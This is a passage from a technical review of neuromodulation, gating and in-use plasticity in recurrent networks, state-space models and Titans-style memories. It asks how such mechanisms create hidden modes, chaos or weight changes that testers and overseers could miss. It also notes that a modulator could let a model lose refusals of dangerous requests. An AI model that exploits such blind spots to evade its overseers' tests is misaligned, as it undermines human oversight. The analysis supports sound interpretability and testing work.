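Networks with a longer tail of strong excitatory weights tended to need a higher m, but the correlation was only 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. In practice, a tester would therefore have to measure each network at intermediate settings.

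The behaviour there was at least fairly orderly, since intermediate values of m produced intermediate outputs. Tsuda and colleagues also trained ten networks to imitate how readily fruit flies respond to sugar, with m = 1 for fed flies and m = 5 for flies starved for two days. At m = 3, which was not used in training, the networks behaved much like flies starved for one day. The 2023 review *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* describes a similar result by Wainstein and colleagues. They trained a recurrent network to identify a picture as it gradually changed from a plane into a shark, and adjusted the gain of the network's units only after training. Raising the gain made the network switch its answer earlier, and lowering it made the network switch later. But when Tsuda and colleagues raised m above the highest value used in training, some networks gave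 inappropriate outputs.

Tsuda and colleagues also shifted the behaviour without changing m. They added a constant input current to the modulated units, as a simple model of electrical brain stimulation, and this pushed the output towards the other behaviour. A network's sensitivity to the current was not significantly related to its sensitivity to m. An overseer who monitored only m would have missed this change, because m alone does not determine the network's mode.

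### NeuraGEM and context that the network infers

In the experiments on directions and on flies, the researchers chose and supplied the context. Hummos, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts*, built a system called NeuraGEM that has to discover the context from its own mistakes. It predicts the next number in a noisy series. The numbers vary around either 0.2 or 0.8, switching between the two without warning after 15 to 50 steps.

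The main network is an LSTM with 32 units. The modulatory signal, which Hummos and colleagues call Z, consists of the activity of two units that inhibit each other, and it multiplies the inputs of the LSTM's units. After each prediction, both Z and the weights W change in the direction that would have reduced the error ε:

ΔW = −α_W ∂ε/∂W

ΔZ = −α_Z ∂ε/∂Z − (decay rate)·Z

The rate α_Z is 0.5 and α_W is 0.001, so Z can follow a change of context while the weights W store what the contexts have in common. The decay term pulls Z back to zero unless the errors continue to hold it at its current value. During testing, the researchers froze W but let Z keep changing, so the network's behaviour still changed, although all of the adaptation went through the two numbers in Z.

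Because Z is separate, Hummos and colleagues could fix it at several values and plot the network's response to a range of inputs at each one. Each value gave a different response curve. When they let Z change again, the first few numbers of a new series moved the system to the curve that fit them. When NeuraGEM ran on its own predictions, it settled in a state that depended on Z, and these states formed a continuous line. This let it handle averages it had not encountered, such as 0.5, by moving to a point between those for averages it had.

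However, a signal that a network finds for itself may not track what its designers expect. Hummos and colleagues also trained NeuraGEM on short sequences, or "stories", from two sources. One step in each story revealed its source, and another step was random. When the source stayed the same for 40 stories at a time, Z came to represent the source. When the source alternated with every story, Z instead followed the random step, which happened to contain weak patterns. In some runs, this error persisted even after the researchers switched to long blocks of stories from one source, and a longer alternating phase made it more likely to persist. The error did not occur when they held Z fixed during the alternating phase.

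The researchers could detect the mistake by calculating how strongly Z depended on each of the two steps, because they had generated the stories and knew which step mattered. An overseer who assumed that Z stood for the source would have misread it.

### Modes in ordinary recurrent networks

Networks can also develop modes without any separate modulator. Hummos and colleagues gave the prediction task to ordinary recurrent networks that could look back over the last 50 numbers during training. These networks had two fixed points near the two familiar averages (a fixed point is a state that a network stays in once it reaches it). From anywhere in between, they moved towards one or the other. They did very well on series like those in training but made larger errors than NeuraGEM when the averages were new (a mean squared error of 0.285 against 0.202).

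They had also learned the usual block length. When a block ran longer than usual, they began to change their predictions at about the time a switch normally came. Hummos and colleagues call this hallucinating switches. A tester who used only blocks of the usual length could not have discovered this behaviour. There was also no separate Z to inspect, because the information about context was in the same 32 units as everything else.

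An ordinary network can still be interpretable. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 related tasks, including the Pro and Anti tasks above. An ordinary input specified which task to perform. The researchers searched for the fixed points under each input and examined how activity moved around them. They found patterns of movement, which they call dynamical motifs, that each carry out a particular step of a computation. For example, tasks that required storing a direction all used the same ring of fixed points, with one place on the ring for each direction. In networks whose units could only have positive activity, separate clusters of units produced the motifs. Silencing one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response.

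So the task label selected and rearranged parts that several tasks shared, much as the modulator does in Costacurta and colleagues' network. Finding this out took Driscoll and colleagues more effort, because they had to locate the fixed points numerically for each combination of inputs, whereas Costacurta and colleagues could begin by plotting a few gates. Costacurta and colleagues still had to analyse the main network to learn how it stored directions. They found that one component of the activity distinguished Pro from Anti, but its sign reversed for half of the directions.

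Driscoll and colleagues also blended the labels of two tasks in 20 steps and followed the network's fixed points from one task to the other. For two tasks about categories, the relevant fixed point moved smoothly. For another pair, DelayAnti and ReactPro, it jumped to a different place partway through and its stability changed (a bifurcation). The researchers acknowledge that a different way of blending the labels might have avoided the jump. Still, although Tsuda and colleagues saw orderly transitions, another network may not behave predictably between two tested settings.

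### Several effects from one signal

A modulator can shift the units' inputs up or down, or it can multiply the connections between them. Vedovati and Ching (2024), in *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics*, compared the two methods in recurrent networks that had to remember a point on a circle and respond according to the context. To perform the same number of tasks, networks that shifted inputs needed up to six times as many units as networks that multiplied connections.

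Multiplying the weights also limits how a modulator can change a network's fixed points, which helps with interpretation. When there is no other input, the fixed points satisfy x = M tanh(x), where M is the matrix of modulated weights. Zero is always a solution, and because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), whenever x is a solution, −x is one too. This holds for every value of m, so multiplying the weights can rotate or reshape the set of fixed points but cannot move its centre away from zero. The trained networks were consistent with this analysis. The rings that stored the remembered points were rotated relative to one another in networks that multiplied connections, and displaced in networks that used shifts. An engineer who knows which mechanism a modulator uses can therefore rule out some changes before testing.

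But engineers have a good reason to combine the two mechanisms. Vedovati and Ching trained 150 networks of each kind with a noisy context signal, then increased the noise. Responses became more variable in networks with only one mechanism, while their variability stayed close to its original level in networks with both. Networks with both also learned a fifth task faster when only the modulation could change. However, they can rotate and displace their fixed points, so the guarantee from symmetry no longer applies.

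Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, tie several effects to the same signal. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce networks with about ten hidden units. Each unit combines three numbers of the modulatory signal into one value p, and p then sets three things:

gain = base gain + 5p, bias = 5p, gate = 1/(1 + e^(−p)).

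The gain multiplies the unit's input, the bias shifts it, and the gate scales the output. At p = 0, a unit with a base gain of 1 has a gain of 1, a bias of 0 and a gate of 0.5. At p = 0.2, these become 2, 1 and about 0.55. No value of m raises this unit's gain without also changing its bias. If the unit's behaviour changes with m, an overseer who can only clamp m cannot tell which of the three effects is responsible. To separate them, someone would have to change the network's equations.

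Claret and colleagues evolved new networks with only one of the effects. With two inputs, gain, bias or gating alone was enough for all five logical functions they tested (AND, OR, XOR, NAND and NOR). With three inputs, bias alone still succeeded in every run, but gain alone succeeded in only 63.3% of runs. The full system computed all five functions with one set of weights in all 30 runs. Besides p, it relied on a different activation function for XOR and a fourth number in m that inverted the output for NAND and NOR. When the researchers gave every task the same m, no run succeeded.

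In one control experiment, they trained networks on the functions other than XOR with tanh as the activation function, froze the weights, and then switched to the sine function that normally makes XOR easy. The networks got XOR right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. The switch alone did not reveal a hidden ability to compute XOR, which training had never required, but a brief period of further training produced one.

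### Gains on spiking networks and analogue chips

The preprint *Neuromodulation enhances dynamic sensory processing in spiking neural network models* adds a modulator to a network of spiking units, which communicate in brief pulses as nerve cells do. The modulator adjusts the network while it processes a sound or other changing input. Mehta and colleagues report that this improved performance most in small networks, and that the extra parameters alone did not explain the improvement.

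In Mehta and colleagues' own chip experiment, a modulator raised the accuracy of a 60-neuron circuit on spoken digits. Researchers cannot calculate how an analogue circuit's error depends on its gains, as they can for a program, so the team measured it. Before training the modulator, they recorded the circuit's responses to every training and validation sound at 16 combinations of the chip's two gains, covering the whole permitted range. They then fitted a curve for each excitatory neuron that related its average firing rate to the gains. They needed this map to train the modulator, but a tester could use the same kind of map to look for unexpected behaviour. The number of measurements grows quickly with the number of gains, which is why the team used only two on the chip.

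Analogue circuits also differ from one another more than copies of a digital model do, because their components vary with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the average. A map from one circuit may therefore be inaccurate for another. Modulation helped all five circuits that Mehta and colleagues built, but by very different amounts.

### How far a readable signal helps

These systems are reasonable evidence that a separate signal helps people understand a network. Researchers could plot the signal, m, clamp it, and in one case predict it from the task, but all the systems are very small.

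| System | Main network | Numbers in m | What sets m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costacurta and colleagues, timing task | 100 units | 3 | A recurrent network of 5 units |
| Hummos and colleagues, number series | 32 units | 2 | The system's own prediction errors |
| Mehta and colleagues, spoken digits | 60 neurons | 3 | A network with 128 hidden units |
| Claret and colleagues, logical functions | About 10 units | 4 | The researchers, by hand |

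Even a short m can have a complex source. On the chip, the modulator has more units than the circuit it controls. In NeuraGEM, each change in Z depends on how the error would respond to Z, which involves all the weights of the main network. Reading m shows which mode the system is in now, but predicting the next mode requires understanding the modulator.

The signal becomes harder to read when it carries more than the context. In the 2018 network's task with two targets, some components of m depended on which target was the good one, and others did not vary with it. The rest never settled and seemed to follow the agent's situation from moment to moment. Costacurta and colleagues deliberately made the modulator less separate from the main network by feeding the main network's activity back into it, for a task that required picking one number out of a list of 25. The system performed about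 as well as an LSTM, whereas ordinary recurrent networks mostly failed. With this feedback, clamping m also cuts a loop through the main network, so the effects of clamping are harder to attribute to the modulator alone.

The laboratory tasks also help because researchers designed them and knew what varied, so they could plot m against the length of an interval or the source of a story. A system in ordinary use may respond to contexts that no one has listed, so its operators may not know what to plot m against.

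## How gates change the stability of recurrent networks

Most of the networks in the previous section changed their behaviour gradually as m changed. But a change in gain can also alter how many stable states a network has. When there is more than one, the same input can lead to different outcomes depending on what came before it. This is the clearest mathematical argument that modulation can create hidden modes, and it applies even to a network with a single unit.

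### One unit with two stable states

Consider a unit that feeds its output back to itself:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(gx).

In the equation dx/dt = −x + tanh(gx), the term −x makes the unit's activity x fade, tanh(gx) sustains it, and the gain g sets the strength of this feedback. The unit is at a fixed point when the two terms cancel, so that x = tanh(gx). Zero is always a fixed point. Near zero, tanh(gx) is close to gx, so dx/dt is about (g − 1)x. Small activity therefore dies away if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1.

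At g = 0.9, zero is the only stable state. A brief input leaves a trace that fades with a time constant of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 1 without feedback. At g = 1.5, activity grows away from zero until tanh levels off. The unit settles near +0.86 if x is +0.001 when the gain rises, and near −0.86 if x is −0.001. The unit is now multistable, since it has two stable states under the same input.

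Suppose we add a constant input u to the feedback, giving tanh(gx + u). At g = 1.5, a unit in the positive state stays positive as long as u is above about −0.21. A stronger negative input switches it to the negative state, and it stays there after the input ends. Someone who starts the unit in the positive state and tests it with inputs between −0.2 and +0.2 will never see the negative state. Testing at g = 0.9 would not reveal either state, because the unit always returns to zero once the input ends.

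In *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020) trained networks built from units of this kind. The network computes each unit's feedback gain, between 0 and 2, from the current input and its own activity, so it can give a unit two stable states or take one away. One task was to recall the first number in a sequence after a long run of random numbers. On sequences of about 600 numbers, LSTMs and the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU) had average squared errors of about 1, no better than always answering zero. Networks whose units also adjusted one another's gains had an error of 0.0005. These averages come from only three training runs, but the gap is large. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to want multistability, even though it makes a network's response depend on its history.

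### A theory of networks with two gates

Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, worked out what gates do in a large network. Each unit i has an internal state h_i that follows

dh_i/dt = σ(z_i)·[−h_i + Σ_j J_ij φ(h_j) σ(r_j)] + I_i.

The output of unit j is φ(h_j) = tanh(g_h h_j), where g_h is the gain. J_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, which the researchers drew at random, and I_i is the external input to unit i. The update gate σ(z_i) multiplies unit i's rate of change, and the output gate σ(r_j) multiplies the output that unit j sends to the other units.

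The network computes both gates from its own activity. For the update gate,

τ_z dz_i/dt = −z_i + Σ_j J^z_ij φ(h_j),

with another set of random connections J^z, and r follows an equation of the same form. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−αz)) then turns z into a gate between 0 and 1. Its steepness α is separate for the two gates (α_z and α_r). When α is 0 the gate is always half open, and when α is very large the gate works almost like a switch. The modulatory signal m is now the full set of gate values, two for every unit, so an overseer no longer has a short list of numbers to watch.

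When all activity is zero, every gate is half open. The feedback is then half as strong as with fully open gates, so this resting state becomes unstable at g_h = 2. In a network without gates, it becomes unstable at 1, as in the single unit. These values apply when there are no biases, which are constant terms that would shift the gates or the units' outputs.

### Slow states that act as memory

Without outside input, the update gate doesn't change where a unit comes to rest, because the expression in square brackets is zero at the same places for every gate value. The exception is a fully closed gate, which freezes the unit at its current value.

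If the update gates are steep, many units are almost frozen at any moment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that this suppresses instability over a wide range of gains. With a constant output gate, the network normally becomes chaotic when g_h exceeds 2, but if the update gates are perfect switches, chaos begins only at about 6.2. Between these values the network is marginally stable, meaning disturbances in many directions neither grow nor fade. In the simplified version of Costacurta and colleagues' network, a pattern lasted indefinitely when its gate was exactly 1. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' network gets close to this condition without precise tuning.

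In a simulation with g_h = 3 and α_z = 30, the network received an input for ten time units, where one unit is a neuron's natural time constant. An input along one of the slow directions left a trace long after it ended, and stronger inputs left larger traces. The trace of an input in another direction soon vanished. Because real gates are never perfect switches, the network is still slightly unstable and the memory eventually disappears, but the rate of instability falls exponentially as the gates become steeper.

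If a tester separates trials with a short pause instead of resetting the network, traces of one trial may remain in these memories, affect the next trial and mislead the tester. A signal to the gates can also erase a memory abruptly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sent a positive input to the update gates of a marginally stable network for 20 time units. This opened more gates and the network became chaotic, so its state was soon unrelated to the earlier one. When the input ended, the network held a new, scrambled state.

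### Sudden chaos from the output gate

A network is chaotic if tiny differences between two runs grow exponentially until the runs no longer resemble each other. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate of this growth, and a positive value indicates chaos. In random networks without gates, chaos develops gradually, with the exponent rising smoothly from zero as the gain passes the point where the resting state becomes unstable.

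With a steep output gate, the exponent can jump from negative to positive while g_h is below 2 and the resting state is still stable. A rough calculation shows how. In a large random network, the strength of the signal a unit receives depends on the average of the squared gate values. At rest every gate is 0.5, so the average is 0.25. In an active network with switch-like gates, about half the gates are 1 and half are 0, so the average is 0.5. Activity strong enough to open and shut the gates therefore helps sustain itself by doubling this average. The resting state becomes unstable when g_h²/4 exceeds 1, at g_h = 2, but an active state can sustain itself once g_h²/2 exceeds 1, at g_h = √2 ≈ 1.41.

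The full theory gives the same two limits and a third. Self-sustaining activity produces new fixed points when g_h exceeds √2, but chaos can last only if g_h exceeds √(8/3), about 1.63. When g_h is just below 2, the network passes through three stages as the output gate gets steeper.

| Steepness α_r | Fixed points | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2.8 | Only the resting state, which is stable | Returns to rest |
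| About 2.8 to 3.5 | Stable resting state and many unstable fixed points | Returns to rest after a short delay |
| Above about 3.5 | Stable resting state and many unstable fixed points | Rests or becomes chaotic, depending on where it starts |

In a network of finite size, the chaos in the last row eventually dies out and the network comes to rest. In larger networks, the chaos lasts longer and a smaller share of starting states leads straight to rest. In a large enough network, the chaos could last longer than any practical test.

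An ordinary input can also make a gated network chaotic. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues applied a constant input, with a different random value for each unit, to a stable network close to this transition, the network became chaotic. The same input suppressed chaos in a network with g_h = 3 that was already chaotic. In random networks without gates, inputs typically only suppress chaos. Testing a gated network without input can therefore overestimate or underestimate its stability with input.

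### What a search for fixed points misses

The usual way to check stability is to find a fixed point and calculate whether small disturbances around it grow or fade. In the last row of the table, this check correctly shows that the resting state is stable, but only against small disturbances. A larger one can start chaotic activity that never comes near the resting state.

Even a complete list of fixed points would not reliably show whether a gated network is chaotic. The new fixed points appear at a lower steepness than chaos does. Their number grows exponentially with the size of the network, but at first they only delay the network's return to rest. The fixed points and their stability therefore look much the same in the second and third rows, although the networks behave very differently. In random networks without gates, the two changes occur together, so a sudden increase in fixed points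 is a reliable sign of chaos. The searches that Driscoll and colleagues used to explain trained networks would need to be combined with long runs from many starting states and inputs.

These results prove that gates can cause this kind of failure, but they don't show that it's common. The theory describes very large networks with random connections, whereas training gives connections structure. Its results for sudden chaos strictly require constant update gates, though Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that they should also hold when α_z is moderate. Biases, which practical networks usually have, can suppress the sudden transition. The researchers conjecture that the transition also occurs in GRUs.

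### Associative memory beyond its usual capacity

Gates can also create many stable states without causing chaos. Goto and colleagues studied an associative memory, a network that stores patterns in its connections and recalls a whole pattern from an imperfect cue. Such a network normally fails when it stores more than about 0.13 patterns per neuron, or 130 patterns for 1,000 neurons. They added an update gate to each neuron without changing the connections.

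In one test, the network of 1,000 neurons stored 400 patterns. It then received a cue whose overlap with one of them was about 0.55, where 1 is a nearly perfect match. Without gates, the network moved towards the pattern, stayed near it for a while and then drifted away. With gates that were either fully open or fully closed, it stayed near the pattern permanently. Some neurons froze while the match was good, and their steady output kept the others from drifting away.

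However, below the usual capacity, the gated network recalls patterns slightly less accurately than the ordinary one. If the gates can be partly open, as they would be in an animal, recall lasts longer but is not permanent. If the gates respond more slowly than the neurons, some must already be more open than others when recall begins.

The gated network's final state also depends on where it starts. Goto and colleagues showed this with just two stored patterns. The ordinary network always ended in one of four states, the two patterns and their inverses. It recalled the first pattern perfectly whether its starting overlaps with the two patterns were 0.4 and 0 or 0.6 and 0.3. The gated network settled in two different states from these two starting points, and further starting points led to many more stable states.

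Someone trying to interpret the network can thus no longer treat a list of stored patterns as a list of its possible final states. A tester who always used the same cue would see only one state from the cloud. However, the final overlap varies continuously with the initial overlap, so tests at several starting points give some idea of what happens between them, which they would not do in a chaotic network.

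Goto and colleagues observed no chaos at the settings they used, which follows from their equations. The connections between neurons are symmetric, so the ordinary network has an "energy" that can only fall as the activity changes. An update gate can slow each neuron's contribution to this fall but can't reverse it, because the gate is never negative. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used random connections that are not symmetric, so their network has no such energy. The absence of chaos therefore depends on the connections and the type of gate, and other gated networks may become chaotic.

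### Gain and perceptual switching

The plane-and-shark experiment in the previous section is closer to practice because it used trained networks. *Evidence from pupillometry, fMRI, and RNN modelling* (Wainstein, Whyte and colleagues, 2025), the full report of that experiment, explains why higher gain made the networks change their answer earlier. The researchers trained 50 recurrent networks to report which of two inputs was stronger as one fell steadily from 1 to 0 and the other rose from 0 to 1. The networks answered correctly about 97% of the time. After training, the researchers tested gains from 0.5 to 1.5.

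They also let the gain g depend on how uncertain the network was:

τ dg/dt = g_tonic − g + γH.

H measures the uncertainty of the network's answer, γ sets how strongly H affects the gain, and g_tonic is the normal gain of 1. The gain therefore rose when the inputs were nearly equal and fell once the answer was clear. With a larger γ, the networks switched earlier.

Wainstein and colleagues studied how the gain affected activity inside the networks by holding the gain and the inputs constant at many combinations of values. For each combination, they ran 100 simulations from random starting states, each lasting ten times as long as the task. When one input was clearly stronger, the network quickly settled at a fixed point, whatever the gain. When the inputs were nearly equal, the activity oscillated and often failed to settle before the simulation ended. The oscillations were large at high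 gain. These oscillations silenced the group of units that represented the old answer and boosted the group that represented the new one.

Someone who tested these networks only with clear inputs would find them stable at every gain and miss the oscillations, which depend on the gain and the input together. The sudden chaos in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' theory also depends on both. The oscillations did no harm here, since they helped the networks switch, and the researchers could trace their cause. When the researchers disabled the inhibitory units that suppressed the old answer's group, the networks switched much later.

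Wainstein and colleagues compared the model with people who watched similar changing pictures. The viewers' pupils were widest when they reported a new object, and wider pupils were associated with earlier switches. Pupil size is only an indirect sign of noradrenaline, so the pupil data are weaker evidence about brains than the simulations are about networks.

### Language models with gates

Results on trained language networks are more reassuring about chaos. Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs with 8 to 128 units to judge whether film reviews were positive. They estimated how many units each active unit activated at the next step. Activity dies out if this number is below 1 and can spread without limit if it is above 1. After training, it was close to 0.9 in the smallest networks and lower in the larger ones. This suggests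 training did not cause runaway activity, but the measure tracks bursts of activity and doesn't test whether two nearly identical runs drift apart.

For Mamba, a gated design for language models, there is a proof. Mamba is a state-space model, which means that it condenses the text so far into a fixed set of numbers and updates them at each token. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write the update of one such number as

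h_t = a_t·h_(t−1) + (1 − a_t)·c_t,

where a_t is a gate between 0 and 1 and c_t is a target value. The new state always lies between the old state and the target. If every target is between −M and M, a state that starts in this range can never leave it.

The proof also limits how far two runs can drift apart from the same starting state. If their targets never differ by more than η, and the step sizes from which the model computes the gates never differ by more than a factor of e^ρ, then the states never differ by more than

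η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

With M = 1, identical targets and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.21, however long the text is. It holds because a small gate adjustment can cause only a small error at each step, and later steps shrink that error enough to stop it from accumulating.

In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' network, the gates respond to the activity they regulate, creating a feedback loop, whereas the gates in a Mamba layer depend on the layer's input, so the state cannot influence its own gate. When Mamba generates text, its output does return as input, and the proof covers this only if the resulting changes in input stay within the stated limits. A 2024 analysis by Halloran and colleagues, summarised in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025), also found no positive Lyapunov exponents in Mamba.

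The bound is very loose in practice. For two small models trained on stock-market data, Humphries and Midgley calculated bounds more than 100,000 times larger than the largest changes they could produce with deliberate attacks. The proof also assumes a slightly different update rule from the one in Mamba's released code, and it extends to that code only if the step sizes have an upper limit.

Even a model whose state cannot grow without limit may behave badly in states that did not occur during training. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied why Mamba and similar models often become much worse at predicting the next token once a text is longer than those used in training. In one version of Mamba-2 trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the numbers in the state was almost twice as large by token 8,192 as at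 token 2,048. They propose that the models fail because long texts produce states that never occurred in training.

Researchers tested this explanation by continuing to train the models with starting states left over from other texts, instead of the usual zeros. After 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models that had trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens worked on texts of 128,000 tokens. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the extra training varied the starting states without using longer texts. The repaired models' states also contained even larger numbers than before, so large numbers alone did not cause the earlier failures.

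This failure is also a practical example of a hidden mode, because tests with texts of the usual length would not reveal it. More training can make it worse. One Mamba-2 model handled long texts well at first and began to fail only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size.

### Transformers and feedback

Most current language models are transformers, which are not recurrent in this sense. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers that also use the earlier text, instead of repeatedly updating a single state. Its output is fed back to it only as new text, so the theory of gated recurrent networks does not apply to it directly.

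Making parts of a transformer recurrent may produce chaos. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) describes a language model with 96 million parameters that applies self-attention repeatedly. The model's largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.196, which indicates mild chaos.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, turned released transformers into a feedback loop without retraining them. A language model normally chooses one token at each step. Jones instead averaged the vectors representing all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and fed the result back as the next input after a fixed prompt. Temperature and steering controlled the loop. Temperature determines how strongly the model favours the most likely tokens, and steering adds a chosen direction to the network's internal activity.

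Changing these settings moved the loop between repeating text and chaos in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Jones examined the smallest model in detail, using a steering direction that separated philosophical sentences from neutral ones. In one region with 262,144 combinations of temperature and steering strength, 30% met the test for chaos. When Jones ran a random sample of those for 100,000 steps, 74% remained chaotic. Jones also proved that two repeating loops were both stable at another setting, so the starting state could determine which one the model entered, as in the single unit with two stable states.

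Chaos also made the results hard to reproduce. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped the calculations, tiny rounding differences altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. A tester who repeated a chaotic run with the same model and settings could therefore get different text.

In ordinary text generation, unlike in this loop, the model chooses individual tokens and adds each one to its context. Jones's results are more relevant to newer methods that feed a model's continuous output back to it during reasoning, though many of these also let the context grow.

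## Networks that control their own learning during use

The gates in the previous section change a network's activity but leave its trained weights unchanged. A modulator can also control plasticity, which is change in the weights while the network is in use. This makes testing harder, because the network people use then has different weights from the one testers examined.

### A signal that controls weight changes

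The simplest rule for modulated plasticity adds a learning rate, η, to the one in section one. The weight w of a connection changes by

Δw = m · η · (activity before the connection) · (activity after the connection).

The learning rate is constant. If it is 0.1 and both units have an activity of 1, the weight rises by 0.1 when m is 1 and falls by 0.1 when m is −1.

Reading m is less informative here than it is for a gain, because m shows only how fast the network is currently learning. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which reflect every past value of m and the units' activity at the time. Clamping m at 0 therefore leaves all earlier weight changes in place.

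Early networks of this kind came from evolutionary algorithms, which vary a population of networks at random and keep those that perform best. Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) review this work in *Born to Learn* and explain that modulators often let a network learn from rewards. Modulators can also reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, by making only the connections relevant to the current task plastic, so that the others don't change. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020) note in *Backpropamine* that these evolved networks outperformed ones without modulated plasticity on various tasks, but had only hundreds of connections.

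Some modulators control learning only during training. Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and colleagues (2018), in *Neuromodulated Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, evolved small controllers that set the learning rate for each layer of an image classifier. Each controller received the layer's position and size, along with statistics about its weights and how they were changing. These controllers stop acting when training ends, so testers can examine the same weights that users will get. Testers could not do this if a modulator kept changing the weights after the tests.

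### Backpropamine and ANML

Miconi and colleagues trained networks with modulated plasticity by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This works for much larger networks than evolution does. In their design, called Backpropamine, each plastic connection has a total weight of w + αH. Training sets w and α, and H changes during use:

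H_new = clip[H + M · (activity before) · (activity after)].

The network itself outputs M, which replaces m · η in the basic rule, so the network computes how much to learn at each moment. The clip function keeps H between −1 and 1. Another version first adds the product of the two activities to a fading trace, and M determines how much of the trace to add to H. This imitates dopamine, which can strengthen connections that were active up to about a second earlier.

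In one task, an agent saw pairs of patterns and had to report whether each pair included the target pattern. The target and the patterns were new in every episode, so the agent could identify the target only from its rewards, over about 15 attempts. Networks with modulated plasticity learned the task, but ordinary recurrent networks and networks with unmodulated plasticity failed. Modulated plasticity also helped agents find a hidden reward in a maze and improved word prediction in LSTMs with millions of parameters.

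Backpropamine has two features that help a tester. H returns to zero at the start of each episode, and the clip keeps each total weight between w − |α| and w + |α|. However, the recurrent layer in the pattern task had 40,000 connections among its 200 units, so nobody could test every combination of weights within these limits. The signal M was also hard to interpret, even though it was a single number. When Miconi and colleagues plotted it, it responded to rewards in a complex, time-dependent way.

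Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, control learning indirectly. Their system, ANML, consists of an image classifier and a modulator that receives the same image. The modulator multiplies the signals entering the classifier's last layer by gates between 0 and 1. When the classifier learns from an error, each weight in that layer changes in proportion to the signal that passed through it:

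Δw = −η · (error signal) · (gate · activity).

A gate of 0 therefore keeps a signal from affecting the current answer and also prevents learning from changing the weights it would have reached. Beaulieu and colleagues argue that controlling learning alone is not enough. Even if an agent stored its chess and cycling skills in separate parts of its network, it would do both badly if both parts sent commands to its muscles at once.

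The researchers trained the modulator by having the classifier learn one handwritten character at a time from 20 examples. They then tested the classifier on that character and a random sample of others, and adjusted the modulator to reduce the errors. After this training, with the modulator's weights fixed, the system learned up to 600 new characters in sequence, over more than 9,000 updates, without catastrophic forgetting.

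This is a large benefit, but the training rewarded the modulator only for preserving knowledge of characters. A similar modulator in a language model might preserve performance on the tasks used in its training but still let the model lose a behaviour those tasks didn't cover, such as refusing dangerous requests.

### Titans and learning from surprise

ANML learns from labelled examples, which are often unavailable in ordinary use. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes language models that can learn from any text they process. Self-attention needs computation that grows with the square of the text's length, so Titans models apply it only to a limited stretch of text. A small memory network stores information from earlier text in its weights, which change while the model is running.

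For each token, two trained matrices produce a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, which is the content to store under it. Given k, the memory network S returns its current answer, S(k). The error is the squared distance between S(k) and v. The "surprise" is the gradient of this error, which shows how the error would change with each of the memory's weights. A token that the memory already predicts well has a gradient near zero and causes little new learning.

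The model then updates the memory in two steps (Behrouz and colleagues use different letters):

u_t = μ_t·u_(t−1) − η_t·(gradient)

S_t = (1 − λ_t)·S_(t−1) + u_t.

The gate η_t controls how strongly the model stores the current token. The term μ_t·u_(t−1) is momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. Without it, the model might miss important details that follow a surprising event but are not surprising themselves. The gate λ_t controls how much the model forgets, from nothing at 0 to the whole memory at 1. The model computes all three gates from the text, so together they form the modulatory signal m. The model reads from the memory by sending it a query, which doesn't change any weights.

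Momentum also lets an input keep changing the memory after the network has processed it. If a surprising token changes a weight by 0.1 and μ is 0.5, the next two tokens add 0.05 and 0.025 even if they cause no surprise. Without forgetting, the total change approaches 0.2.

Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans models with up to 760 million parameters. The models outperformed transformers with the same attention window, and some could find information in texts of more than two million tokens.

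### How quickly a few inputs can rewrite a memory

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Nested Learning*, use a simpler memory that shows what η does. Their memory is a single matrix S, which answers a key k with Sk. If k and v are single numbers, the error is

½(v − Sk)²,

and its slope with respect to S is −(v − Sk)k. One step of size η against the slope gives the delta rule:

S_new = S + η(v − Sk)k.

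The memory therefore changes in proportion to the difference between the correct value and the value it currently returns. Suppose S starts at 0 and the same pair, k = v = 1, arrives three times. Each update reduces the remaining difference by a fraction η.

| Updates | S when η = 0.1 | S when η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.999 |

The same rule can overwrite an existing response. If S is 1 and new inputs pair k = 1 with v = −1, a single update at η = 0.9 takes S to −0.8, which reverses the answer's sign. At η = 0.1, reversing the sign takes seven updates. Titans computes η from the text, so a test whose inputs keep η low could make the memory seem much more stable than it would be with other inputs.

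An update for one key can also affect other keys. In a larger memory, where the keys are lists of numbers, the answer to another key k′ changes by

η(v − Sk)(k · k′),

where k · k′ measures how much the two keys overlap. If the keys have length one and overlap by 0.5, half of the change carries over. If they are at right angles, none of it does. This is one way in which harmless learning could alter a response that no one meant to change.

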